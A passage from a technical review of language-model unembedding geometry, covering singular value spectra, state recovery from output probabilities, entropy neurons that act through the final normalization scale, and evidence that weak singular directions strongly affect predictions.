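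By this measure, the spectrum depends strongly on training settings. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, in the style of the open language model family OLMo. Larger batches gave higher effective ranks, and weaker weight decay gave much lower ones. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. The break seen in GPT-2 Small may therefore not appear in other models, even ones of the same quality.

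Some of their smallest models predicted well despite an extremely low effective rank, but got much worse after quantization. A plausible reason is that these models kept useful distinctions in weakly stretched directions, where rounding errors could swamp them.

Models also differ in whether they use one matrix for both the input embedding and the unembedding, which is called tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. In LLaMA-2 13B, which is also untied, Cancedda found that the largest singular value of the input embedding is only twice the second largest, a smaller ratio than in the unembedding.

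A tied matrix serves as both the input embedding and the unembedding. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) reports that tied matrices resemble the unembeddings of comparable untied models more than their input embeddings. Output gradients cause this bias by dominating early in training, and strengthening the input gradients reduced it. This result suggests that a tied unembedding should have roughly the same spectrum as an untied one.

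*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives a reason to expect tied and untied matrices to differ in their largest singular values. Guha measured the cosine similarity between token embeddings in dozens of models. In one group, the average was typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all of those models had tied matrices. If the rows have equal length and an average cosine of $c$, the largest singular direction accounts for at least a share $c$ of the summed squared singular values. Centring removes exactly a share $c$, so tying may mainly enlarge a component that the softmax ignores. But the tied models also tend to be narrower, so width could explain part of the difference. These averages don't show how the smallest singular values behave.

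If a model ties its weights, so that the rows of the unembedding are also the input embeddings, then a vector orthogonal to every row is orthogonal to every token embedding. Any component the residual stream has along that vector must come from position embeddings or later layers. GPT-2 Small ties its weights, so this holds approximately for the directions that its unembedding nearly erases.

### Recovering the state from the probabilities

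If the unembedding erases almost nothing, it should be possible to work backwards from the output. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that it is. Let $n$ be the normalized final hidden state, and choose one token $r$ as a reference. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the gap between their logits, so for any other token $t$

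$$\log p_t - \log p_r = (w_t - w_r)\cdot n.$$

The left side contains only probabilities, and the right side is linear in the state. Choosing $d$ tokens besides the reference gives $d$ such equations, or $y = A n$, where $y$ is the list of log-ratios and the rows of $A$ are the differences $w_t - w_r$. If $A$ is invertible, someone who knows the weights can compute $n = A^{-1}y$ exactly. Someone who sees only the probabilities has $y$, which is the state up to an unknown linear map.

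The proof that $y$ is linear in $n$ holds for any unembedding. Recovery also requires $A$ to have full rank. Nazir and colleagues note that otherwise the recovered state loses information. A suitable set of tokens exists exactly when the centred unembedding has no null space, because adding a vector orthogonal to every difference $w_t - w_r$ would change all logits equally. An unembedding with 50,257 rows in 768 dimensions almost certainly contains enough independent differences, so in a typical model the unembedding and softmax together lose no information about the normalized state.

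Nazir and colleagues used the theorem to reconstruct hidden prompts. They compressed each probability distribution from the target model to a short list of log-ratios, then trained a second model to guess the prompt from this compressed output. With a single prediction as input, this method recovered 24.3% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method that used the full distribution. For the base version of Llama 2, the figures were 27.0% and 26.6%. The compression apparently lost no information useful for recovering the prompts.

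Even so, they got better results with $d + 100$ random tokens than with the first $d$ in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first $d$ have nearly dependent rows. With such rows, $A$ can have full rank and still be almost impossible to invert accurately.

Suppose a model of width 2 has three tokens with unembedding rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 0.001)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the third token is the reference. The first log-ratio is then the first entry of the state, and the second is the second entry divided by 1,000. An error of 0.01 in each log-ratio causes an error of 0.01 in the recovered first entry and 10 in the recovered second entry. Both entries can be recovered from exact probabilities, but the second is practically lost if the probabilities are rounded to a few digits.

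Similarly, the dozen weakest directions of GPT-2 Small are outside the exact null space but appear to be in it when the model's outputs are measured with limited precision. The attack by Carlini and colleagues failed to count most of them even in 32-bit arithmetic.

Without the weights, an outsider also can't read distances between states directly from the outputs, because the unknown linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. But normalized states have a fixed length, so their logits lie on an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that fitting this ellipsoid reduces the unknown from any invertible matrix to an orthogonal one. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, which preserves distances, so in principle the outputs alone determine how far apart two normalized states are.

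## Neurons that change confidence by writing where the unembedding does not read

A vector that the unembedding maps to zero can still change the prediction if the model adds it before the final normalization. The vector has no direct effect on the logits, but it lengthens the state, so the normalization divides the rest of the state by a larger number. Some neurons in trained models lower the model's confidence this way.

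### A write that changes only the scale

In the toy model, the vector $(2, -2, -2, 2)$ has a dot product of zero with each of the three unembedding rows. Adding it to $x = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ gives $(5, -1, -3, -1)$. The dot products with the rows are still 6, 2 and −2, but the standard deviation rises from 2.24 to 3, so the logits shrink from 2.68, 0.89 and −0.89 to 2, 0.67 and −0.67. Token A is still the most likely, but its probability falls from 0.84 to 0.75.

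The write has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature to $3/2.24 \approx 1.34$. In general, if $v$ is an unread vector with mean zero, adding it to a state $h$ multiplies every logit by $\sigma(h)/\sigma(h+v)$, where

$$\sigma(h+v)^2 = \frac{\lVert Ph\rVert^2 + 2\,Ph\cdot v + \lVert v\rVert^2}{d}.$$

The middle term is negative when the state has a component pointing against $v$. If that component is large enough, the write shortens the state and raises confidence. For example, adding $(-2, 2, 2, -2)$ to $(5, -1, -3, -1)$ gives $x$ again, and A returns to 0.84. The same neuron could therefore raise confidence on one input and lower it on another.

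Researchers usually measure confidence by the entropy of the prediction, $-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The first write above raises the entropy from 0.51 to 0.69, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens.

### Why the bias makes the temperature approximate

The toy model has no LayerNorm bias. A bias $b$ would add $w_t\cdot b$ to the logit of each token $t$, regardless of $\sigma(h)$. As the write grew, the prediction would therefore approach the one that the bias alone would give, which is usually not uniform.

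Suppose the toy model has the bias $(-0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which adds −1, 0 and 1 to the logits of A, B and C.

| Vector added to $x$ | Standard deviation | Probabilities without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.27, 0.12 |
| (2, −2, −2, 2) | 3.00 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 |
| (6, −6, −6, 6) | 6.40 | 0.55, 0.29, 0.16 | 0.22, 0.32, 0.46 |

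With the bias, the largest write ranks C first, even though the unembedding maps that write to zero. Small changes of scale are still close to a change of temperature. RMSNorm has no bias, so with it, a write that the unembedding maps exactly to zero changes only the temperature. But trained unembeddings rarely have an exact null space, so in practice a write usually also has a small direct effect on the logits.

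### How researchers found these neurons

Each neuron in an MLP layer multiplies its activation, which depends on the input, by a fixed vector of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons.

According to Stolfo and colleagues, Katz and Belinkov first noticed that a few neurons in GPT-2 have unusually large output weights but hardly interact with the unembedding. They guessed that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues later independently found such neurons and named them entropy neurons. They showed that increasing the activation of an entropy neuron changes the entropy of the prediction more than increasing that of other neurons. It remained unclear how entropy neurons did this and what they did on ordinary text.

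Stolfo and colleagues looked for last-layer neurons with long output vectors and little effect on the differences between logits. They measured that effect with a score called LogitVar,

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_t\cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right),$$

the variance over all tokens $t$ of the cosine similarity between the token's unembedding row and the neuron's output weights. They centred the unembedding first, so a neuron that raises every logit equally scores zero, just like one that moves no logit at all.

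A long output vector suggests that the neuron is useful, because weight decay would tend to shrink weights that did nothing to lower the loss. In GPT-2 Small, six neurons stood out on both criteria, and they write almost entirely to the dozen or so directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

### Total effect and effect at a fixed scale

No later layer uses a last-layer neuron's output, so the neuron can affect the prediction only by changing the vector that the final normalization divides or the number it divides by. Stolfo and colleagues separated these two effects with mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset.

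They computed the loss after each ablation twice. For the total effect, they recomputed the normalization scale from the changed state. For the direct effect, they kept the scale from the original run. Each effect is the absolute change in loss, averaged over 25,600 tokens of C4, a collection of web text.

If the toy neuron writes $(2, -2, -2, 2)$ and its average output is zero, ablating it turns $(5, -1, -3, -1)$ back into $x$. The probability of A rises from 0.75 to 0.84 when the scale is recomputed. The output does not change if the scale is fixed at 3, so the neuron affects the output only through the scale.

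For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in that model, because there are only two possible routes and the experiment blocks one of them without retraining or altering anything else.

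Stolfo and colleagues then compared this result with where neurons write. For each neuron, they computed the share of its output vector's length that lies in the effective null space, and the share of its effect that depends on the scale (one minus the ratio of direct to total effect). The neurons with the largest share of their output in the null space were also those whose effect depended most on the scale. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. The scale accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma.

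The singular values of the unembeddings may explain part of this variation. Xu found none near zero in the Pythia models, so a neuron that writes to the weakest directions of a Pythia unembedding also changes the logits directly. But LLaMA-2's singular values show no sharp drop either, and its neurons still act mainly through the normalization scale. Stolfo and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture and training settings but did not test which ones are responsible.

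Stolfo and colleagues also identified a second group, called token frequency neurons, that change confidence without using the scale. They raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M (neuron 417 of layer 23, counting from 0) makes the prediction less confident by pushing it towards the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. A large effect on entropy is therefore not enough to show that a neuron works through normalization.

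### Hedging on repeated text

Language models become very confident when a passage repeats, because they can copy the continuation from its first occurrence. Attention heads called induction heads do much of this copying. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages from C4, each repeated once. On the second copy, loss and entropy fell sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

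They then clipped each neuron's activation on the second copy so that it never exceeded its average on the first copy. Clipping neuron 11.2378 cut the entropy, which was already low, by up to 70% at a single position. On ordinary C4 text with a repeated sequence of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20%.

Clipping neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy instead. A negative middle term in the formula for $\sigma(h+v)^2$ could explain this, but Stolfo and colleagues did not check whether these two neurons shorten the state.

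Neuron 11.2378 seems to work as a hedge. On general text, it slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one C4 example, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA-2 7B showed the same pattern.

The neuron's activity depends on the induction heads. Forcing the strongest induction head in GPT-2 Small to attend only to the first token reduced the neuron's average activation on repeated text from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average on repeated text reduced it only to about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general signal that text is repeating, and much less to which tokens are repeating. *INTRYGUE* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty when a model answers from retrieved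 documents, objects that this evidence covers only exact repetition. The evidence does not show whether the link holds when a model has to reconcile a document with what it learned in training.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If entropy neurons work by changing the normalization scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. The modified layer still subtracts the mean, so changing the state along the uniform direction still does not affect the model's output, but changing the state's length now does.

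Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned on web text in between. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLP layers, then replaced those before attention, and lastly the final one. They also penalized differences between positions in the standard deviation of the final states. This took 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, with about half a million tokens per step. As a control, they fine-tuned ordinary copies for the same number of steps.

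| Model | Original loss | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These losses are on held-out text from the fine-tuning collection. The models without LayerNorm had lower loss than the originals on this text, but only because they had trained on similar text, so the control is the fairer comparison. On a filtered sample of the Pile, a different collection, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version of each model. Training for longer did not close the gap.

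On the unfiltered Pile sample, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because of three of the 10,000 texts. These three contained characters missing from the fine-tuning data, such as tabs and form feeds, and the loss on some single tokens reached the millions. A final normalization limits the gap between two logits. Without it, a state with an unusually large norm can make the model almost arbitrarily confident, including in wrong predictions like these.

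Baroni and colleagues then looked for entropy neurons by ranking last-layer neurons by the ratio of weight length to LogitVar. For both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, the same neurons ranked highest in all versions of the model. Without LayerNorm, their output weights were still long and pointed mostly into the effective null space.

Mean-ablating the top three neurons together in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, however, the same ablation did not measurably change either. The results for GPT-2 Small were similar.

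### How strong this evidence is

The mechanism predicts this result, but the result is less independent evidence for it than it looks, because much of it follows from simple algebra. If a neuron still writes to directions that the unembedding nearly erases, and the scale is constant, the neuron can't directly move the logits much. The experiment confirms that these neurons had no other important route to the output. Stolfo and colleagues had already shown the same for most of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, by holding the scale fixed without retraining the model.

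The fact that the neurons survived fine-tuning is also only weak evidence that they still serve some purpose, because fine-tuning was short. At the published settings, standard weight decay would shrink an unused weight in GPT-2 Small by less than 0.2% over 300 steps.

Fine-tuning alone also weakened the neurons. Ablating them had a clearly smaller effect in the control models than in the originals, perhaps because the effective null space had become slightly smaller. In the models without LayerNorm the effect fell further, to nearly zero, and only this further drop can be attributed to removing LayerNorm.

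The evidence is mixed on whether models without LayerNorm are overconfident because they have lost these neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm lowered the average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53, about 12%, while ablating the top three neurons in the original model lowered it by little more than 3%. In GPT-2 Small, ablating three neurons in the control model brought its entropy to the level of the version without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms contribute.

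GPT-2 XL does not fit the pattern. Ablating its top three entropy neurons moved its confidence in the opposite direction from that in the smaller models. Its version without LayerNorm also had slightly higher entropy than the control, 2.38 compared with 2.36. The mechanism permits either direction, but this model gives little support to the idea that these neurons mainly restrain confidence.

### What direct logit attribution misses

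Direct logit attribution is commonly used to find which components of a model raise a token's logit. It splits the logit into one term for each component of the final state $r$, with the normalization scale fixed at its value in the original run, so a component with output $c$ gets the score $u_t\cdot c/\sigma(r)$. An entropy neuron gets a score near zero for every token, however much it changes the prediction.

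Deleting the component and recomputing the scale gives the actual effect. It differs from the attribution by

$$u_t\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right).$$

The first factor comes from the rest of the state, and the second measures how much the component changes the scale. So the error can be large for any component that noticeably changes the state's length, even if it also writes in directions the unembedding reads.

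In the toy state $(5, -1, -3, -1)$, the write $(2, -2, -2, 2)$ has an attribution score of 0 for token A. Removing the write raises A's logit from 2 to 2.68, so the write's actual effect on it is −0.68.

Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. For the correct token's logit, the average gap between attribution and actual effect was 49% of the average size of the effect. It was 58% in the fine-tuned control and 0% without LayerNorm, where the two calculations are identical by construction. They used single logits instead of differences between logits, so some of the error may be a shift common to all tokens, which would not change the softmax output.

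A fixed scale is still useful because the attributions add up exactly to the logit, apart from the bias, whereas the actual effects do not. In the toy state, removing $x$ and leaving only the write makes every logit zero, so the effect of $x$ on A is 2. The effect of the write is −0.68, so the two effects add up to 1.32, while the logit is 2.

The method is also fairly safe for comparing two nearly tied tokens. If the rest of the state gives both tokens almost the same logit, a change of scale hardly alters the gap between them. The method is unsafe for questions about confidence, because a component may affect confidence entirely through the scale. At the last layer, it takes little compute to calculate a component's effect with both a fixed scale and a recomputed one, and the difference shows how much of the effect attribution misses.

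### Newer models

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) searched for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B. It selected neurons with a low LogitVar and a large share of their output vector in the effective null space, and found some in every model. In Llama-3-8B, however, these neurons had shorter output weights than other neurons. This doesn't rule out the mechanism, because a neuron's effect on the length of the state also depends on its activation, which has no upper limit in Llama-3-8B. But the search did not test whether the neurons act through the normalization scale.

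They say the null space starts where the singular values drop sharply, but in all four newer models it covers the same 2.34% of the width. That looks more like a fixed rule than four separate drops. Xu also found that the singular values decline smoothly in Llama-3.1-8B and several Pythia models.

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying. Their prompts state a falsehood and then repeat its beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from its training, or produce something else. Mean-ablating the entropy neurons changed which of these the model did in 0.1% to 1.0% of cases. At least 90% of random sets of the same number of neurons caused fewer changes when ablated.

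Ablating entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B made 6.2% of the answers that had been neither copied nor learned in training switch to copying, compared with about 0.2% for random sets of neurons. Answers learned in training switched no more often than under random ablation. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, which is a strong claim given such small effects.

The experiment is also weak evidence about the normalization mechanism. The models always chose their most probable token, and changing the temperature never changes which token is most probable. In Llama-3-8B, the last MLP layer's output goes only to the final normalization, an RMSNorm with no bias. Ablating neurons that wrote exactly into the null space therefore could not have changed any answer. The changes must come from the part of the neurons' output that the unembedding does read. That part is not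 zero, because 99.5% of the outcomes in Llama-3-8B changed when Tighidet and colleagues instead held the roughly ten neurons far above their average activation.

Training a base model to follow instructions seems to change these neurons very little. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Each pair shared eight or nine entropy neurons, with nearly the same ratio of weight length to the logarithm of LogitVar. Changes in the neurons' output weights therefore probably don't explain differences in confidence between the two versions. The neurons could still activate differently on the same text, because their activations depend on what the earlier layers compute.

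## Small logit changes that alter the prediction

Moving the state along a direction that the unembedding shrinks but does not remove can affect the prediction substantially, even if the logits barely change. The size of a logit change is a total over the whole vocabulary, whereas the prediction usually depends on a few plausible tokens. Moving along a direction in the exact null space can affect the prediction only through the normalization scale.

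### Logit distance and the Fisher term

Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the logit of token $t$, and let $V$ be the number of tokens. The logit distance is the sum of the squared changes after centring, which equals a sum over pairs of tokens:

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{s<t}(\delta_t-\delta_s)^2.$$

Each term is the squared change in the log-odds of two tokens (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), and every pair has the same weight. GPT-2 Small's vocabulary has about 1.26 billion token pairs. If ten tokens are plausible in a context, only 45 of those pairs consist of two plausible tokens.

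The prediction change is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. For small changes it is approximately equal to the Fisher term,

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s<t}p_s\,p_t\,(\delta_t-\delta_s)^2,$$

which weights each pair by the product of its probabilities. This is half the variance of the logit changes when each token counts according to its probability.

Xu illustrates the difference with the sentence "She poured the milk into the", where a model might give "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. If the logit of "cup" rises by $e$ and that of "glass" falls by $e$, the logit distance is $2e^2$. Only the pair "cup" and "glass" has weight in the Fisher term. Its log-odds change by $2e$ and its weight is 1/4, so the Fisher term is $e^2/2$. With $e = 0.5$, the probability of "cup" rises to 0.73, and the Fisher term of 0.125 is close to the exact KL divergence of 0.120.

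The same change to two tokens that each have a probability of one in a million still gives a logit distance of $2e^2$, but the Fisher term is only about $e^2/1{,}000{,}000$.

The two measures can also rank changes in opposite orders. Suppose 10,000 equally unlikely tokens share a total probability of 0.1%, and a change raises half of their logits by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. The logit distance is 100, which is 200 times that of the "cup" and "glass" change with $e = 0.5$, but the Fisher term is 25,000 times smaller than for that change.

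In a real example from quantization, Kadav and colleagues shifted Phi-4-mini's unembedding before rounding it. With a quantizer that takes typical activations into account, the shift raised the squared logit error on tokens with probabilities below one in a million from about 133,000 to 289,000, but lowered it from 35 to 13 on tokens with probabilities of at least 1%. The total logit error doubled, but the KL divergence from the original model fell from 0.94 to 0.26.

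For a step along a single singular direction, $D$ and $F$ are both proportional to the squared singular value, so this factor cancels in $F/D$. A small singular value reduces the total effect of a step of given length, and one close enough to zero makes that effect negligible, but the effect per unit of logit distance need not be small.

### The bottom band against random changes

In the version of 4 November 2026, Xu measured both quantities in the ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen3 base models whose singular values decline smoothly into the bottom band. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens each, used the final hidden state at the last token, averaged it over 512 documents, and tested on the other 1,024.

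For each test document, Xu replaced the state's component in the bottom band with the average component and left the rest unchanged. For comparison, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces of the same dimension, rescaling each random change to the length of the band's change. Xu kept the normalization scale at its original value, so the changes could affect the output only through the unembedding.

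In every model, the band's changes moved the logits on average only 0.09 to 0.29 times as far as random changes did. But on average they changed the prediction and the loss several times more. When Xu defined the band without centring the unembedding, the prediction change was 3.9 to 11.2 times that of random changes. The band's changes also replaced the most probable token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes.

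Xu then compared $F/D$ across all twenty 5% bands of the spectrum. In most bands it stayed within about a factor of two of the random value, but it rose steeply over the last few and was highest in the bottom band in every model. In one run, $F/D$ in the bottom band was 12 to 38 times the random value.

High variance alone does not seem to explain the bottom band's effect. States vary unusually much along the band, but when Xu tested a subspace of the same size along the directions in which the states vary most, its $F/D$ was only 0.4 to 2.5 times random. Across Xu's further tests, recomputing the normalization scale multiplied the band's prediction change, relative to random, by only 1.00 to 1.21, so the effect comes mainly from the logits themselves.

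Those further tests covered earlier token positions, computer code and two instruction-tuned models, for a total of 56 combinations. The bottom band had the highest $F/D$ in all of them. The comparison at equal length failed only for Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code.

Removing the top band's component raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 in nine of the models, and removing the bottom band's raised it by 0.17 to 1.23, so the bottom band is not the most important part of the state overall. The top band affects the loss through large changes to the logits.

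Matching the lengths also hides how much real states differ within the band. Before rescaling, the band's changes had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of the random changes in eight of the ten models. For Llama-3.1-8B the factor was 4.5, and without rescaling the band moved the logits slightly more than a random subspace did (1.19 times the logit distance). The claim that the band barely moves the logits therefore fails for this model, because its real states differ so much along the weakly stretched directions.

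### The average and the typical document

The band's effect on the prediction per unit of logit distance was larger than the random effect in 83% to 93% of documents. Its total effect was larger in only 47% to 68%, because the band moves the logits several times less, which in many documents cancels its higher effect per unit.

The loss is even more uneven across documents. Xu subtracted the average loss change under random changes from the loss change under the band's change. For the median document, this excess was close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.02. The tenth of documents with the largest excess contributed 63% to 115% of the total, where a figure above 100% means that the other documents' combined excess was negative. The bottom band therefore matters more than a random subspace on average, but in some models this is true for little more than half of individual documents.

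In the Pythia models, the excess was largest where the original prediction was most confident. It ranged from 0.23 to 2.02 in the lowest-entropy third of documents and from 0.01 to 0.33 in the highest-entropy third.

### Why likely tokens differ along weak directions

A singular value measures how widely the whole vocabulary spreads along a direction. A few likely tokens can still be far apart along a direction where nearly all other tokens coincide.

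A made-up unembedding has width 2 and 1,002 tokens. Of 1,000 unlikely tokens, half have the row $(1, 0)$ and half have $(-1, 0)$. The other two tokens are "cup", with the row $(3, 1)$, and "glass", with the row $(3, -1)$. The squared singular values are about 1,018 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second. If the normalized state is $(10, 0)$, "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of almost exactly one half.

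| Step from the state (10, 0) | Logit distance | Probabilities of "cup" and "glass" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 along the first coordinate | 1,018 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 along the second coordinate | 2 | 0.88, 0.12 |

To check whether trained models look like this, Xu took the unembedding rows of the two most probable tokens in each document, $w_1$ and $w_2$. A change to the state moves these tokens' log-odds by the change's dot product with $w_1 - w_2$, so Xu measured what share of this vector's squared length lies in the bottom band. A random direction would have a share of 5%. For two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the expected share equals the band's share of the squared singular values, roughly 2%. For the two most probable tokens, the share was several times 5%. Across the twenty bands, the ratio of the most probable tokens' share to the random tokens' share followed $F/D$ closely,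 with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between the logarithms of the two quantities.

Most of this effect is a property of common tokens in general. When Xu sampled token pairs in proportion to the tokens' average probability, the pairs had 7.2 to 10.8 times the share of uniformly sampled pairs. The candidates in a given context had only 1.29 to 1.59 times the share of those probability-weighted pairs. The weak directions thus seem to separate common tokens from each other. Common tokens are a small part of a vocabulary of 50,000 or more, so their differences add little to the singular values.

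Xu checked two predictions of this explanation. First, the loss excess should appear only in documents where the leading pair differs a lot along the band, and it stayed near or below zero until the share passed 5%. Second, raising the softmax temperature should remove the effect, because it makes the token probabilities more equal, which evens out the weights in the Fisher term. At a temperature of 0.5, the band's prediction change was 3.6 to 10.4 times the random baseline. At 8, it was 0.09 to 0.30 times the baseline, about the same as the ratio of the logit distances.

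Xu also transplanted the band's component between documents, using donors whose most probable token was the recipient's second most probable. In nine models, the transplant closed a median of 15% to 54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds, beyond what random transplants of the same length achieved. In Qwen3-8B the estimate was 13%, with an interval that included zero. Randomly chosen donors produced no such selective effect in any model. But the recipient's candidate tokens usually have almost no probability in a random donor, so the donor provides little information about the choice between them.

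The milk example oversimplifies the mechanism. Only 27% to 51% of the band's excess prediction change came from probability moving between the two leading candidates. Another 44% to 64% came from probability moving between that pair and all other tokens. In eight models, when the band's change displaced the top token, the runner-up replaced it less often than under random changes, so a third token often became the top prediction. These results fit better with the band separating common tokens in general than with it storing the choice between two particular candidates.

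It is unknown why training would arrange the unembedding this way. Xu cites theoretical work on linear models in which the logit gaps between plausible tokens settle at finite values, while the gap between plausible and implausible tokens keeps growing. This difference could leave the distinctions among plausible tokens in the weak directions. It would also suggest that the strongest directions serve to rule out implausible tokens, but Xu's data do not establish that.

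### Truncating the unembedding

A common way to compress a matrix is to delete its smallest singular directions. Of all matrices with the reduced rank, the result has the smallest summed squared error in its entries relative to the original. If directions with small singular values mattered little for the prediction, deleting them should do less harm than deleting random directions.

Xu deleted 5%, 10% and 20% of the unembedding's directions, replacing the state's component along them with its average, and did not retrain. Choosing the directions by singular value raised the loss more than choosing them at random, in all ten models and at all three percentages. At 20%, the extra loss was 0.11 to 1.24. Xu then ranked the same singular directions by the average Fisher term that removing each one would cause, measured once on the 512 separate documents. Deleting the lowest-ranked 20% raised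 the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 less than deleting 20% at random. At most 27% of the directions chosen by the two rankings were the same.

Xu presents this as a drawback of judging directions by distance. But a third method in the same experiment also used a distance criterion, choosing the subspace whose removal causes the smallest squared logit error on real states, and it beat the Fisher ranking in most models. The important difference is that this method accounts for where the states vary, while ranking by singular value does not, and the states vary a lot in the bottom band. So the experiment is good evidence against ranking by singular value alone, but, as Xu acknowledges, it doesn't show that compression needs a measure based on probabilities.

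### Does this refute the effective null space?

Stolfo and colleagues describe the weakest directions of the unembedding as an effective null space, whereas Xu finds that the weakest directions matter disproportionately. They mostly studied different directions in different models.

| Claim | Model | Directions | Singular values | Conflict with Xu's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues: hardly any effect on the logits | GPT-2 Small | Last 12 of 768 | Near zero | No |
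| Stolfo and colleagues: neurons that write there act mostly through the scale | LLaMA-2 7B | Last 40 of 4,096 | Small, no sharp drop | Open |
| *HARP*: safe to ignore for the prediction | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Last 5% | Small | Yes |

These results do not conflict for GPT-2 Small, because its last dozen singular values are close to zero and Xu did not test any GPT-2 model. A high $F/D$ also cannot rule out an effective null space, because the singular value cancels from that ratio. The relevant measure is the total prediction change for a realistic step. If one direction's singular value is a twentieth of another's and the pattern of logit changes is otherwise the same, an equal step along the first direction has a Fisher term 400 times smaller.

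In the Qwen3 models, one band contains both near-zero directions and directions that are merely small. When Xu left out the two or three near-zero directions, the band's prediction change relative to random rose from 3.5 to 7.7 in one model and from 4.1 to 8.5 in the other. The near-zero directions had been adding length with almost no effect on the prediction, as expected of a null space, while the small directions produced the effect.

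In Pythia, the results of Stolfo and colleagues support Xu's, because the entropy neurons act mostly through the logits rather than the normalization scale. This makes it hard to justify calling the weakest directions of those models a null space.

*HARP* conflicts with Xu. It argues that dropping the last 5% of singular values loses nothing important because they are so much smaller than the rest, and reports that the truncated matrix predicts tokens with negligible error. The argument about size relies on the sum of squared singular values, which counts all tokens equally. In Xu's ten models, the bottom band accounts for only about 2% of that sum, but removing it does disproportionate damage.

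Xu repeated *HARP*'s removal in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models *HARP* used, with the same unmodified unembedding. This changed the prediction 4.3 times as much as random removals of equal length. The original top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals. Differences in the test text may partly explain the contradiction, since *HARP* scored text that the model had generated by always taking the most probable token, while Xu used web text. The generated text might have fewer close contests between tokens, but this may not explain the difference, because the removal harmed the Pythia models' predictions most where those models were most confident.

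Joshi and colleagues removed the smallest 5% to 15% of singular values and found that task accuracy hardly changed. This is compatible with Xu's results, because a model can assign much less probability to the right token and still answer correctly.

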